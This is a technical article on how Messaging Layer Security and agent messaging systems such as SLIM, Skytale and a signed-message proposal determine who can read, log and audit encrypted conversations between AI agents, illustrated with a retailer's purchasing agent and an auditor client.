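# Auditing encrypted messages between AI agents: what Messaging Layer Security allows

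## How MLS decides who can read a message

Messaging Layer Security (MLS) is an internet standard for encrypting group conversations so that only a group's current members can read them. The encryption is end-to-end, meaning that the communicating endpoints can decrypt the messages but the services that carry them cannot. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, specifies MLS in *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol*, or RFC 9420 (Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues, 2023). *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture*, or RFC 9750 (Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, 2025), describes the services around the protocol and the security it should provide. Both documents were written with messaging apps for people in mind, but several systems now use MLS to carry messages between AI agents, programs in which a language model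 reads incoming text and decides what to write or do next.

Suppose a retailer runs a purchasing agent, Buyer. In an MLS group it negotiates with Seller, a manufacturer's agent, and with Shipper, the agent of a haulage firm. Buyer agrees to a price that nobody in the retailer's finance department can explain, and someone there wants to read the exchange. The servers that carried it hold only ciphertext, the scrambled form of the messages. Several parties might want the readable text, and they stand in different places:

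- Buyer's deployer, here the retailer, controls the software and the machine on which Buyer's end of the conversation runs.
- The model provider is the company whose model generates and reads Buyer's text, often on its own servers.
- The network operator runs the servers that pass the encrypted messages along.
- The deployers of the other members, here the manufacturer and the haulage firm, have their own copies of the conversation and their own reasons to read it or to keep it quiet.
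- A public authority, such as a court or a financial regulator, has legal powers and no technical position at all. It has to work through one of the others.

Whether any of them can read the exchange depends on who holds which keys at which moment.

### Clients, credentials and two services

The basic unit in MLS is the client, a set of keys and an identity that software uses. Barnes and colleagues define a client as "an agent", in the older sense of software that acts for somebody. A person with a phone and a laptop usually has two clients. A client that belongs to a group is called a member, and members hold the group's secrets.

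Each client has a signature key, with which it signs what it sends, and a credential, which ties that key to a name. The standard defines two types of credential. A "basic" credential asserts, without proof, that the key belongs to Seller. The other type is an X.509 certificate, the kind websites use, in which a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to the named party. The authentication service is whatever does the vouching, and it can be a company's certificate system or two people who compare key fingerprints over the phone. MLS can establish that the same key signed yesterday's offer and today's, but it relies on the authentication service to establish whether that key belongs to the manufacturer.

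The delivery service stores clients' public keys and passes messages between them. Barnes and colleagues assume that the authentication service is trustworthy, but their design requires little trust in the delivery service. An application has to supply both services, which has kept MLS out of some systems. *Ember* (2026), a design for a messenger without servers, treats MLS as the benchmark for group messaging and leaves groups to future work. *Secure Group Key Agreement on Cyber-Physical System Buses* (2026) uses only the key tree at the core of MLS, because the rest of the protocol needs the two services.

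### How a client gets in and out

Before any group exists, each client uploads KeyPackages to the delivery service. A KeyPackage is a signed bundle containing the client's credential, a list of the protocol features it supports, and a public key that others can use to encrypt an invitation to the client. Each KeyPackage should be used for only one invitation, but clients may leave one "last resort" package for repeated use so that an attacker cannot make them unreachable by using up the supply.

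Buyer starts the group alone, with a random secret. To add Seller, it downloads one of Seller's KeyPackages, checks the signature and the credential, and produces a proposal, a Commit and a Welcome message. The proposal, "add Seller", takes effect only through the Commit, which also begins a new epoch, a period with fixed membership and one set of group secrets. The Welcome goes to Seller, encrypted under the key from Seller's KeyPackage, and contains the secret Seller needs to compute the new epoch's keys.

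Removals and key refreshes work the same way, with a proposal and then a Commit. Two members may send Commits at the same time, and the group can accept only one, so Buyer normally waits for the delivery service to send Buyer's Commit back before applying it. A member cannot commit its own removal, but it can propose to leave, and another member must then commit the removal.

### The tree

A group needs new keys whenever its membership changes. The simplest way to distribute them is for one member to encrypt the new secret separately for each of the others, which is slow because a group of N members requires N − 1 encryptions. In many older group messengers, each member had its own "sender key" and sent it to the others over one-to-one channels. Replacing everyone's sender key then takes a number of messages that grows with the square of the group's size. *Session* (2020), which describes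 another encrypted messenger and discusses MLS as it stood in draft, gives the work of expelling a member and rekeying as on the order of N² with sender keys and log N with MLS.

The saving comes from a binary tree with one member at each leaf. Suppose the retailer's audit department also has a client, Auditor, and the four leaves are Buyer, Seller, Shipper and Auditor. One node sits above Buyer and Seller, another above Shipper and Auditor, and the root above those two nodes. Every node can have a key pair. Any member may know the public keys, but a member may know a node's private key only if its leaf is under that node.

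Now Buyer refreshes its keys. It makes a new key pair for its own leaf and picks a random secret, p0, for the node it shares with Seller. It runs p0 through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, to get p1, the secret for the root. Buyer encrypts p0 to Seller, which can then compute p1. Buyer also encrypts p1 once, to the key that Shipper and Auditor share. Shipper and Auditor cannot work back from p1 to p0, so nobody learns a key that belongs to another branch. One more one-way step from p1 gives the commit secret, which all four members now share.

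Buyer needed two encryptions, compared with three if it had encrypted to each member separately, a difference that hardly justifies using a tree. In a group of 1,024 members with a full tree, it would need 10 instead of 1,023. The tree is not always full, because a new member does not yet hold the keys of the nodes above it, and each removal empties the nodes above the removed member's leaf. The next Commit then has to encrypt to some members individually. According to some of the protocol's developers, writing in The Stack's *RFC 9420 aka Messaging Layer Security (MLS)*, the number of encryptions grows with the logarithm of the group's size only "after a short warm-up period".

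Three negotiating agents could manage without the tree. It matters for auditing because it lets a member encrypt to everyone except one, which is how a group shuts out a former reader.

### From one epoch's secret to the next

The commit secret does not encrypt messages. Each client mixes it with a secret left over from the previous epoch, and everything else follows from the result. In simplified form, with F for a one-way function and n for the number of the epoch:

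```
epoch secret (n)       =  F( init secret (n-1), commit secret (n), group context (n) )
init secret (n)        =  F( epoch secret (n), "init" )
encryption secret (n)  =  F( epoch secret (n), "encryption" )
```

The init secret carries over into the next epoch. The full formula can also mix in a key that the members agreed on by other means. The group context is public data that consists of the group's identifier, the epoch number, a hash (a short fingerprint) of the tree with all its credentials, and a running hash of past Commits. Because the formula includes the group context, the keys depend on the member list. If Seller's software had a different list of members from Buyer's, the two would compute different epoch secrets and could not read each other's messages.

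From the encryption secret, each member can compute a separate chain of keys for every sender s:

```
chain (s, 0)        =  F( encryption secret (n), position of s in the tree )
message key (s, j)  =  F( chain (s, j), "key" )
chain (s, j+1)      =  F( chain (s, j), "secret" )
```

A sender uses each message key once. As soon as a client has encrypted or decrypted a message, it must delete that message's key and every secret it could use to recompute the key. It may keep unused keys for a while in case messages arrive out of order.

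Someone who steals a secret can therefore read only the messages whose keys can be derived from it. According to Beurdouche and colleagues, a message key exposes a single message. A sender's chain secret exposes that sender's later messages in the same epoch, but none of the earlier ones. The group's secrets for an epoch expose every message sent in it.

Forward secrecy, one of the two protections that result, means that stealing today's keys does not reveal earlier messages. It depends entirely on clients deleting old keys. Since the members share the keys, one client that fails to delete them puts the whole group's earlier messages at risk. A client that has been offline for weeks is a particular danger because it still holds old keys, and Barnes and colleagues advise applications to evict such members.

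Post-compromise security lets a group regain secrecy after a member's keys are stolen, once that member has refreshed them. Barnes and colleagues suggest refreshing every few hours or days. The repair takes effect only when the other members process the Commit that contains the new keys, and it works only if the thief merely listens. A thief who takes part in the protocol can send key updates in the victim's name, and the honest members then have to remove the compromised client. If the thief has also copied the signature key, the victim needs a new credential as well.

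### An auditor in epochs 6 and 7

Back to the retailer. Its audit department has Auditor admitted for a while, and then the group removes it.

| Epoch | What begins it | Members | Can Auditor read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Shipper refreshes its keys | Buyer, Seller, Shipper | No |
| 6 | Buyer commits the addition of Auditor | Buyer, Seller, Shipper, Auditor | Yes |
| 7 | Seller refreshes its keys | Buyer, Seller, Shipper, Auditor | Yes |
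| 8 | Buyer commits the removal of Auditor | Buyer, Seller, Shipper | No |

Auditor's Welcome message contains a secret that lets Auditor derive the epoch secret for epoch 6. To get the epoch secret for epoch 5 from it, Auditor would have to run F backwards. Auditor therefore couldn't decrypt the messages from epoch 5, even if it had collected all their ciphertext from the delivery service.

Auditor can read epoch 7's messages because it has both secrets needed to derive that epoch's keys. It computed the init secret of epoch 6, and when Seller refreshes its keys, Seller encrypts the new path secrets so that every current member, including Auditor, can derive the commit secret.

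To remove Auditor, the other clients empty its leaf and every node above it, and Buyer sends fresh secrets to Seller and to Shipper. Auditor still holds the init secret of epoch 7 and the old key it shared with Shipper, but Buyer encrypts nothing to that key, so Auditor cannot get the new commit secret. It would need both the init secret and the commit secret to derive the keys for epoch 8.

An epoch ends when a Commit takes effect, not after a set time. If a member proposes removing Auditor, Auditor can therefore keep reading new messages until a Commit puts the removal into effect. To keep this gap short, Barnes and colleagues require a member that has seen a valid proposal to send a Commit before it sends any more content. After its removal, Auditor may also keep its secrets for a short time to decrypt messages from epoch 7 that arrive late.

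Joining the group suits an auditor who knows in advance which negotiation to watch, but most investigations begin afterwards. If an odd price appeared in epoch 4, an auditor who joins in epoch 6 cannot read the message containing it, because MLS has no way to grant access to earlier messages. Some member would have to hand over messages it had kept. Beurdouche and colleagues allow applications to build a mechanism for this outside MLS, but warn that it may weaken both forward secrecy and post-compromise security.

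### Who can change the member list

Group membership determines who can read messages, and the network operator does not control it. Beurdouche and colleagues write that a malicious delivery service "cannot add itself to groups or recover the group key". It can still withhold or delay messages, or permanently block one member's Commits, and the other members will not always notice. This matters most when someone else has already broken in, because an operator working with that attacker can withhold the key refresh that would have locked the attacker out.

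The guarantee also depends on the credentials. The delivery service distributes the KeyPackages, and with basic credentials nothing cryptographic connects a name to a key. A dishonest operator could therefore pass off its own key as Seller's unless the members check in some other way. A dishonest authentication service is worse, because it can vouch for a false key under any type of credential. An attacker could then join as another device belonging to an existing member. Proposals to let police join group chats unseen rely on this weakness. Beurdouche and colleagues recommend key transparency, a public log of the keys issued under each name, so that the owner of a name can spot a key it didn't request.

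MLS does not allow anyone to add or remove a member "without informing all other members". However, the notice goes to each member's client, and whether a person sees it depends on the application, which may not display every change in large groups. Beurdouche and colleagues recommend displaying all changes or at least keeping a log that users can inspect. With agents, there may be nobody watching a screen, so somebody has to decide whether to notify the model or the deployer of a new member, or only record the change in a file.

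The list can also undercount readers, because it counts clients, and several machines can share one client's keys and appear to the group as a single member. Beurdouche and colleagues describe this as a privacy measure for people who don't want to reveal how many devices they own. The drawbacks are that the machines must stay synchronized and that an attacker who takes over one of them may find it easier to lock the owner out. A deployer could use a second machine with the same keys to read the group's messages without any change to the list.

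Outsiders can influence a group's membership if the group names them as external senders, one of two ways they can do so. Every member knows the external senders' signature keys. An external sender may propose to add or remove a client, mix in a pre-shared key, change the group's settings, or restart the group under new parameters. Barnes and colleagues give the example of an automated service that proposes adding a newly hired employee to the team's group. External senders have no message keys, so they cannot read messages and must send their proposals unencrypted. A member still has to commit a proposal for it to take effect, so a compliance department acting as an external sender could propose adding Auditor but could not force the group to admit it. Committers should include every valid proposal that the application's policy permits, but other members should not reject a Commit merely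 because it omits one.

The second way is the external join. A member publishes a description of the group's current state, including a public key to which outsiders can encrypt. A newcomer uses it to write its own Commit and join, even if everyone else is offline. The existing members' clients process that Commit and can refuse it. Each published description works for only one join, because the join begins a new epoch. Beurdouche and colleagues treat publication as an authorisation, so anyone who obtains the description may join, subject to any rules the application adds. A group that publishes one relies on those rules and on credentials to keep strangers out.

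MLS lets any member add or remove a client and leaves any restrictions to the application, which can reserve that right for an administrator. If the Commits are encrypted, though, each client has to enforce the rule itself. Two clients with different rules will eventually disagree about whether a Commit is valid, and after that they cannot communicate.

*Room Policy for the More Instant Messaging Interoperability (MIMI) Protocol* (Mahy, 2026) gives an example of such rules. It is an unfinished IETF draft for chat between different companies' services. Each participant has one role, and each role has a list of permitted actions. A room's policy can assign roles to outsiders in advance based on their credentials. For example, anybody from human resources may enter a room about employee benefits as a moderator. A policy could also let the hosting service remove and ban participants but not add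 them. Policies can forbid, permit or require logging. If a policy requires logging, it must name at least one client that does it, so that other participants' software can detect the logging and decide whether to stay. A policy can also let newcomers receive old messages, though Mahy notes that this substantially weakens forward secrecy.

*MLS Associated parties* (Kohbrok and Robert, 2024) proposed a role between member and outsider. The group would share a separate series of keys with a named party, such as the delivery server, and all members would agree on who that party is. The party would follow the group's public state, including its membership. The shared keys would be derived from the epoch secret through one-way steps, so the party could not use them to compute the message keys. The draft was an individual proposal and expired in April 2025.

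### What the carriers can still see

An operator who cannot read Buyer's messages still learns a good deal about them. Every encrypted message shows the group's identifier, the epoch number and the message's length. It may also include a field that the application leaves readable for servers to use. The operator can count messages, time them and see how often the group changes its keys. MLS encrypts the sender's position in the tree, but the operator can still see which network address each message comes from and where its servers deliver it.

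The length of an encrypted message can reveal its content. Barnes and colleagues give the example of Alice asking Bob which day they are going to the movie, where the ciphertext's length alone could reveal that the answer is "Wednesday". Senders can add padding to hide the length, but the standard does not require it.

An observer can sometimes tell who belongs to a group. Members can send proposals and Commits encrypted or unencrypted, and some applications leave them unencrypted so that the server can enforce policy or store a copy of the tree for newcomers. An observer who sees every such unencrypted message can reconstruct the member list. Even if proposals and Commits are encrypted, a Welcome message contains a hash of the newcomer's KeyPackage, and whoever stores the KeyPackages can match the hash to the right one. How much the list reveals about a member depends on the member's credential,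 which may hold an email address or a pseudonym.

The retailer's finance department could learn from the operator's records that Buyer's group was unusually busy on the night of the deal and, in many configurations, who belonged to it, but not what anyone offered.

### What members do with what they have read

All these protections are against outsiders. Beurdouche and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the whole network and can read, inject or delete anything on it, but only group members can decrypt the messages. Every member gets the full text. *Session* states that MLS "does not aim to protect against a malicious member or compromised device". No group encryption could protect messages from a malicious member, because a member that can read a message can also copy it.

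The duty to delete applies only to keys. Beurdouche and colleagues note that applications often keep the decrypted text, and recommend encrypting it in storage and deleting it promptly if thieves might reach the device. A client that keeps old message keys for its records breaks a requirement of the standard and lets a thief decrypt any recorded ciphertext that those keys fit. Saving the decrypted text instead complies with the protocol, although a thief who finds the file no longer needs to break any encryption.

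So Buyer's deployer doesn't need special standing in the group to read Buyer's conversation. It can have Buyer's software keep an endpoint log from the first message on, recording outgoing messages before encryption and incoming ones after decryption. It could also ask for an archive member, which the other members would see on the group's member list. The manufacturer and the haulage firm can keep their own logs, and the retailer cannot prevent them.

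Buyer's client decrypts Seller's offer, and Buyer's software passes the text to the model. If the model runs on the model provider's servers, the offer arrives there in readable form, over a connection outside MLS. The provider is not a member and does not appear on any list, so Seller cannot tell from the protocol whether such a reader exists. How long the provider keeps the text is between it and the retailer.

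A public authority that wants the content must get it from one of these holders, or have its own client admitted to the group to read future messages. An order served only on the network operator yields ciphertext and traffic records.

Saved messages can also serve as evidence. Encryption alone proves only that some member of the group wrote a message, since every member can compute the keys. Each message also carries its sender's signature, and Beurdouche and colleagues say that MLS can support services in which a recipient has to prove to the provider who sent something, for example to report abuse. A log that keeps the signed originals is therefore stronger evidence than one that keeps only the text. However, within an epoch, one member can resend another's signed message, and it will look new. If Seller's "yes, 500 units" appears twice in the log, the signatures cannot show whether Seller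 agreed twice. Applications can make such copies detectable by putting a serial number inside each message.

The protocol has no message that lets one member check what another has kept. When the group removes Auditor at the start of epoch 8, the other members know that it cannot read messages sent from then on. They have to trust the audit department about what happens to anything Auditor kept from epochs 6 and 7.

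## SLIM: agent messaging with optional encryption

An application built on MLS has to supply its own delivery service and rules about who may join a group. Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM) supplies both for AI agents. It comes from AGNTCY, an open-source project that develops infrastructure for agents. Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues (2026), all at Cisco, wrote its specification, *Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)*. Version 03, dated 2 November 2026, is an individual draft submitted to the IETF. It is not a standard, no working group has adopted it, and it expires on 6 May 2027.

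Much of the traffic between agents consists of calls, in which one program sends a request and waits for the result. Agent2Agent (A2A) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) both work this way. Agents use A2A, an open protocol, to describe themselves and exchange tasks and messages, and they use MCP to access tools and read data sources. SLIM can carry both protocols, and it also lets an agent send one request to a group and collect an answer from each member.

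### Nodes, session layer and moderator

SLIM messages pass through servers called routing nodes, which forward them by name. A name has four parts, which identify the organisation, the namespace, the service and the individual running program. Buyer's name might begin with "retailer/purchasing/buyer" and end with an identifier that SLIM derives from Buyer's authenticated identity. Each node keeps a table of its connections and a table of subscriptions to names, and forwards a message to the connections whose subscriptions match the name.

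The session layer runs inside each agent's application. It sets up conversations, tracks group membership, resends lost messages if the deployer has configured it to, and performs MLS operations when MLS is on.

Each group has a moderator, the only participant that may invite or remove members, whereas MLS itself lets any member do both. According to AGNTCY's *Groups*, part of the SLIM documentation, the moderator is the program that created the group. To add Seller, Buyer's session layer locates a running copy of Seller, sends it an invitation and receives a KeyPackage. It then sends the Commit to the existing members, collects their acknowledgements, and sends Seller the Welcome.

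The existing members acknowledge the change, but AGNTCY describes no step where they approve it. The retailer can add Auditor on its own if Buyer moderates, but has to ask the manufacturer if Seller does. The moderator can also end the conversation for everybody by leaving, because the other participants then close their sessions.

A separate control plane can register nodes, distribute routes and monitor the network. It is optional, and messages do not pass through it.

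### One offer, without MLS and with it

Suppose Buyer has created a group, invited Seller, and now offers to buy 500 units at 40 euros each. Buyer's application passes the text to its session layer, which adds a header with the session type, session identifier and message number. A second header holds the sender's name, the destination's name and forwarding data. The message goes through a network operator's routing node to Seller.

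Without MLS, SLIM protects the text only with TLS, the encryption that websites use, and a deployment can leave that off too. TLS covers one hop at a time, so the node decrypts what arrives from Buyer, looks up the destination, and encrypts the message again for the next hop. In between, it holds the offer as readable text. The node needs only the headers to route the message, but the protocol doesn't prevent its operator from copying the rest. Muscariello and colleagues write that without MLS, content "is not protected from routing nodes beyond any transport encryption in use". AGNTCY's *Transporting OpenTelemetry over SLIM* (2026) notes that TLS often ends even before the node, at a load balancer or a proxy. Whoever runs those machines can then read the offer as well. The two companies could still hide it by encrypting it themselves before they pass it to SLIM.

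When MLS is on, the session layer encrypts the offer inside Buyer's application, and only the destination application decrypts it, as AGNTCY explains in *Sessions*. The node handles the message as before, but the content behind the headers is now ciphertext.

| Place | Without MLS | With MLS |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's and Seller's applications | Readable offer | Readable offer |
| Wire between an agent and a node | Ciphertext if TLS is on, otherwise everything readable | Encrypted offer; headers readable if TLS is off |
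| Routing node | Headers and readable offer | Headers and ciphertext |
| Control plane | Not on the message's path | Not on the message's path |

So if the retailer's finance department or a court wants the text of a negotiation that ran without MLS, the node's operator may be able to provide it.

With MLS on, the operator can still see traffic data, which reveals more in SLIM than in MLS alone. A plain MLS group identifier can be a meaningless number, but a SLIM name includes the organisation and the service because the nodes route by them. The operator can therefore tell that the retailer's purchasing agent is in touch with the manufacturer's sales agent, and its subscription table shows which connections receive a group's messages. For calls, SLIM also puts the names of the service and the requested method in the message's metadata. Muscariello and colleagues do not specify whether MLS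 encrypts that metadata. If it does not, an operator could see that Buyer called a method named "accept_offer", but not the price.

### How the specification loosened in 2026

Earlier versions of the draft treated encryption as part of SLIM. In February, Muscariello and colleagues wrote that an endpoint that publishes messages "MUST belong to an MLS group" to encrypt them for its readers. They kept that sentence in the July version, where they also described MLS as an encryption envelope "around every message payload" and wrote that routing nodes see "only metadata and an opaque encrypted blob".

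By November, SLIM no longer required MLS. A session "may use MLS", the abstract calls end-to-end encryption optional, and the security section opens by stating that SLIM's security properties "depend on deployment configuration". The document gives no reason for the change.

The new wording matches the software, where MLS is a setting. Groups that an administrator creates through AGNTCY's management service have MLS on by default, but a single option turns it off, as AGNTCY's *slimctl channel-manager create-channel* documents. AGNTCY's sample configuration for the service includes two groups, one with MLS and one without. The project's home page, AGNTCY's *Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging*, presents encryption from source to destination as a feature of SLIM but doesn't mention that it is optional. A manufacturer whose agent joins a SLIM group therefore has to check whether that group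 uses MLS before it can rule out that the operator can read the messages.

Identity checks are also optional in version 03. When a deployment turns them on, the session layer verifies who a peer is and whether the name it uses belongs to it. Without them, the identifier at the end of a name is only an address, so a log entry under Seller's name would prove little more than that a message carried that name.

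### When the moderator is a service

The moderator can be separate from the negotiating agents. In AGNTCY's *SLIM Channel Manager*, it is a standalone service that connects to a node like any other application, creates groups, and changes their membership on request. AGNTCY also lets a deployment hand moderation to the control plane.

SLIM's Channel Manager weakens the claim that the network operator cannot read anything. It creates MLS groups and carries out their key changes. The creator of an MLS group is a member and holds the group's secrets, so the Channel Manager must have the keys to decrypt the group's messages, although AGNTCY does not describe it as reading any. If one company runs both the routing nodes and the Channel Manager, MLS does not prevent that company from reading the messages.

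AGNTCY restricts how the Channel Manager can change a group's member list. Whoever signs the request to create a group owns it, and the service needs that owner's signature before it adds or removes anyone. But by default the service also accepts unsigned requests, which create groups without an owner. Groups listed in the configuration file have no owner either, so whoever edits the file controls their membership. The signature requirement applies only to membership changes and doesn't limit what the service can do with the secrets it already holds.

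The Channel Manager can also save those secrets to disk, because it can store its MLS state in an encrypted database so that groups survive a restart. A passphrase normally protects the database, but an administrator can choose to do without one. The service then derives the encryption key from its own public name, which AGNTCY says protects against tampering but not disclosure. In that case, anyone who copied the database could recover the groups' current secrets.

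### What a deployer can log

The retailer can keep its endpoint log inside Buyer's application, where the session layer delivers the text in readable form.

AGNTCY publishes a toolkit, the *Observability SDK*, for recording what agents do. It builds on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting logs, measurements and traces from software, and covers SLIM, A2A and MCP traffic. The developer has to start the toolkit in the agent's code, mark the functions to record, and specify where to send the data. In the setup described in AGNTCY's *IOA Observability SDK*, the records go into a database on the deployer's own machines. The toolkit also passes session and workflow identifiers from one agent to the next, so that an analyst can join the agents' separate records into one trace.

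The published data format can record everything the retailer's finance department wants to know. AGNTCY lists fields for an event's input and output, the receiving agent, the communication channel, and any policy the event triggered. The measurements specific to SLIM cover delays, errors, messages per second, and the path a message took, but contain no message text.

The log may not contain the price of 40 euros. According to *Agentic Data Plane*, by the data-streaming company Redpanda, OpenTelemetry's tools for generative AI record the text of prompts and responses "only when asked" because that text can be sensitive. Microsoft advises developers to record such content only in development or testing. A retailer that followed this advice in production could look up when Buyer called its model and how long the calls took, but not what Buyer offered. AGNTCY's format also allows a deployer to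 keep only a percentage of traces, and its tools can delete or black out fields before they reach the database. These settings are sensible for protecting customers' data, but they make it harder to reconstruct a deal.

The fields AGNTCY lists also don't include the sender's MLS signature, so the retailer could not use them to prove that Seller's key signed an offer.

### Gaps in the record

In *Observability and Evaluation*, AGNTCY promises "a complete view of a run", covering what each agent did and which agents interacted. That holds if somebody has instrumented every agent and can collect all the records. When agents belong to different companies, each deployer controls only its own. Buyer's log contains what Seller wrote in their shared group. If Seller and Shipper also have a group without Buyer, the retailer's log has no trace of it, and the retailer may not know it exists.

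Even within a shared group, one member's log can miss messages. A SLIM participant may go offline without leaving the group. The other members then stop waiting for its acknowledgements and exclude it from new keys until it comes back. If Seller and Shipper settle a delivery date while Buyer is offline, Buyer's log will lack those messages, and AGNTCY describes no way for Buyer to fetch them. Sessions can also run without acknowledgements and retries, in which case a message may fail to arrive without anyone receiving an error.

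The network has no archive to fill such gaps. Under version 03 of the specification, a SLIM application can save its session state so that it can rejoin after a restart, but it can't save the messages. One of the SLIM documents is inconsistent on this point. *An Overview of Messaging Systems and Their Applicability to Agentic AI* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2026) compares SLIM with five other ways of carrying messages between agents. Its paragraph on compliance and auditing credits SLIM with "optional message persistence" that helps to meet regulatory requirements, but its comparison table agrees with the specification and lists SLIM's persistence as "Not supported".

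Kafka, a widely used message system in the same comparison, keeps messages on its servers' disks and can replay them, which Muscariello and colleagues call valuable for auditing agents' decisions. Kafka usually relies on encryption in transit and on access rules at the server, so the server can read what it stores. With MLS on, SLIM prevents the server from reading messages, so an auditor loses the central record that a server like Kafka's could have supplied.

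The logging toolkit records only functions that a developer has marked, and anyone who can change the agent's code can remove the marks. SLIM's own components have a separate tracing module for debugging and performance monitoring. According to AGNTCY (2025), one environment variable, a setting made outside the program, overrides the module's other logging settings, and if it names only particular parts of the software, all the other parts log nothing. An administrator might do this simply to reduce noise, but someone reading the log later could mistake the missing entries for inactivity.

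AGNTCY's documents don't describe a way for an outsider to confirm that a deployer's log is complete. The retailer can use its log to investigate its own agent if it trusts the people who maintain the software. The manufacturer or a regulator would have to trust that the retailer's log is complete or compare it with one that another member kept.

### A recorder inside the group

AGNTCY has built a demonstration in which the recorder is a member of an encrypted group, though the agents in this group don't negotiate. A monitoring program creates a SLIM group and invites an application and a collector. The application reports its number of connections and its response times, and the collector stores these figures for display on a dashboard. MLS encrypts the figures in transit, and the collector can read them because it is a member of the group.

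When response times exceed 200 milliseconds, the monitoring program invites a diagnostic agent. That agent gathers figures for ten seconds, sends them to a GPT-4 model on Microsoft's Azure service for analysis, and reports what it found. The monitoring program then removes the agent. The figures therefore go to two places outside the encrypted group, the dashboard and the model provider.

The collector is close to an archive member, a member whose only task is to store what it receives. In the demonstration, it stores performance data. AGNTCY suggests that agents coordinate over A2A in separate groups that would not include the collector. AGNTCY's *OpenTelemetry over SLIM* describes how the project's software can also send traces and logs through encrypted groups, and these logs could in principle include message text. AGNTCY says the purpose is to monitor and repair systems, and does not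 present any of this as a way to audit what agents have agreed.

### XMTP and Skytale

Two other services offer MLS to agents. XMTP, an open-source messaging network, advertises encrypted group chats for several agents and default anonymity for users. XMTP's *Secure interoperable agents* focuses on attackers who intercept or alter messages between a user and an AI service. On compliance, it covers only data-protection law in Europe and California, for which it cites encryption, support for access and deletion requests, and open source code. It does not discuss record-keeping duties or who besides the participants might read a message after it arrives.

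Agents that use SLIM can connect to Skytale, whose channel names follow SLIM's format. Skytale's *Channels* explains that all channel messages use MLS and that each channel is an MLS group whose members can all decrypt its messages. The relay, Skytale's counterpart to a routing node, receives ciphertext, a channel identifier and delivery data. Skytale's *Security Architecture* says that the relay stores no keys or readable text, but acknowledges that the relay can identify which agents belong to a channel and currently does nothing to hinder traffic analysis.

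The same document lists a compromised SDK, the software that runs inside the agent's process, among the threats that Skytale does not protect against. An attacker who controls that process has the readable messages and the keys in its memory. An endpoint log also relies on the messages being readable there. The SDK never gives group keys to the application and deletes old ones, so a deployer who wants a record has to save the text as the agent sends or receives it. Skytale's document describes no feature for logging this text, and no role for an auditor other than joining the channel.

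## Signed messages between agents of different owners

Buyer's log shows what the retailer's software recorded, but the manufacturer or a court may not trust that record. *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026) proposes messages that carry proof of who wrote them. Agents exchange these messages over A2A, inside MLS groups. Version 03 of the proposal, dated 1 August 2026, is an individual Internet-Draft intended for experimental status. Its one implementation, an open-source program called Atom, runs on "a small public network".

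### Why TLS is not enough between companies

Chapman considers agents that act for independent parties, such as two businesses, or a citizen and a public body. These agents usually rely on TLS, which leaves messages readable at any point along the way where a connection ends. Chapman says this could be at a gateway, a broker, a hosting provider, or the platform that operates either agent. A manufacturer may be willing to tell a retailer its lowest price without wanting any of these intermediaries to know it.

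The intermediaries can also be agents. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that requests a loan applicant's credit score from another agent through three other agents. Without encryption, all three see the score. *AgentCrypt* uses its own encryption scheme instead of MLS. In tests on 914 scenarios, the agents reasoned correctly in at least 84%, but the encryption kept the data private in all of them because it did not depend on the agents' reasoning.

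MLS prevents the gateway and the broker on Chapman's list from reading messages, but it protects less against the platform that operates an agent. If Seller's MLS client runs on that platform's machines, the platform controls an endpoint and can read the messages there.

### The envelope

Chapman's signed message is called a Governed Object. It is a block of JSON, a common text format for structured data. In simplified form, Seller's offer might look like this:

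```
id:         a value that Seller never uses again
issuer:     Seller's identifier, which contains its public key
issued at:  1 December 2026, 14:05 UTC
type:       price offer
payload:    500 units at 4000 cents each
purpose:    coordination:proposal
expiry:     24 hours after issue
signature:  made with Seller's private key over the fields above
```

The purpose states what the recipient may use the payload for. Chapman argues that companies now put such limits in contracts, which the receiving software cannot access when it handles the data.

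A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, but two programs can write the same JSON with the fields in different orders. The signer and the verifier therefore first convert the object to one fixed form, with sorted field names and no extra spaces. Chapman advises against decimal fractions in the payload because programming languages write them differently, so the example gives the price in cents.

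A sender can state the expiry as a lifetime in seconds, a fixed end time, both, or not at all. If the sender gives both, the message expires at the earlier of the two. Chapman added that rule after writing test cases from the specification and running them against Atom. Atom checked only the fixed end time, so a sender could have extended a short-lived message indefinitely by adding a distant end time.

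### One key for signing and for membership

An agent's name in this scheme is a type of decentralised identifier (DID) that encodes the agent's public key, so anyone who has the name can get the key without looking it up in a directory.

Agents present this name in a basic MLS credential, which on its own doesn't prove that the name is theirs. Chapman therefore requires the client to sign its MLS messages with the key in its DID. Software that receives a KeyPackage compares the two keys and must refuse the client if they differ.

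The drawback is that a thief who steals this one key can both act as Seller in its groups and sign offers in its name. Replacing the key also means taking a new name, since the name is the key. Business partners then have to learn in some other way that the new name belongs to the same manufacturer. Chapman accepts that a DID only "denotes control of a key" and relies on a separate layer of credentials to link it to a legal person.

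### The designated committer

Chapman allows a deployment to name a designated committer, the only member that may create Commits. In Atom's group sessions, the host is the designated committer. Like SLIM's moderator, the host decides whether Auditor gets into the group and how long Auditor stays.

Each receiving client enforces the rule by rejecting any Commit whose attached sender name is not the committer's. That name is only a label on the outside of the message. Chapman recommends checking it against the MLS signature but does not require this, and Atom so far relies on the label. A compromised server on the route might therefore get a false label past the check.

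The committer has to deliver every Commit to every current member. A client that misses one stays in the old epoch and cannot decrypt later messages. The only repair in the draft is to drop the session and set up a new one. An archive member's record would stop at the missed Commit.

Commits travel without MLS encryption, so an intermediary that terminates TLS can follow who joins and leaves the group. The application's own list of participants is less reliable because, for example, the host might leave the room without a Commit that removes its client from the MLS group. Chapman tells deployments to treat MLS membership as the authority on who can decrypt, and an auditor who wants to know who could read a message should do the same.

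### Six checks before an agent may act

Before Buyer acts on Seller's offer, its software must carry out six checks in a fixed order and reject the message at the first failure:

1. The object has the required fields in the required form.
2. The signature matches the public key in the issuer's DID.
3. The issuer is the MLS member that sent the message.
4. The object has not expired.
5. Buyer has not already accepted an object with the same id from the same issuer.
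6. The stated purpose is on Buyer's own list of permitted purposes.

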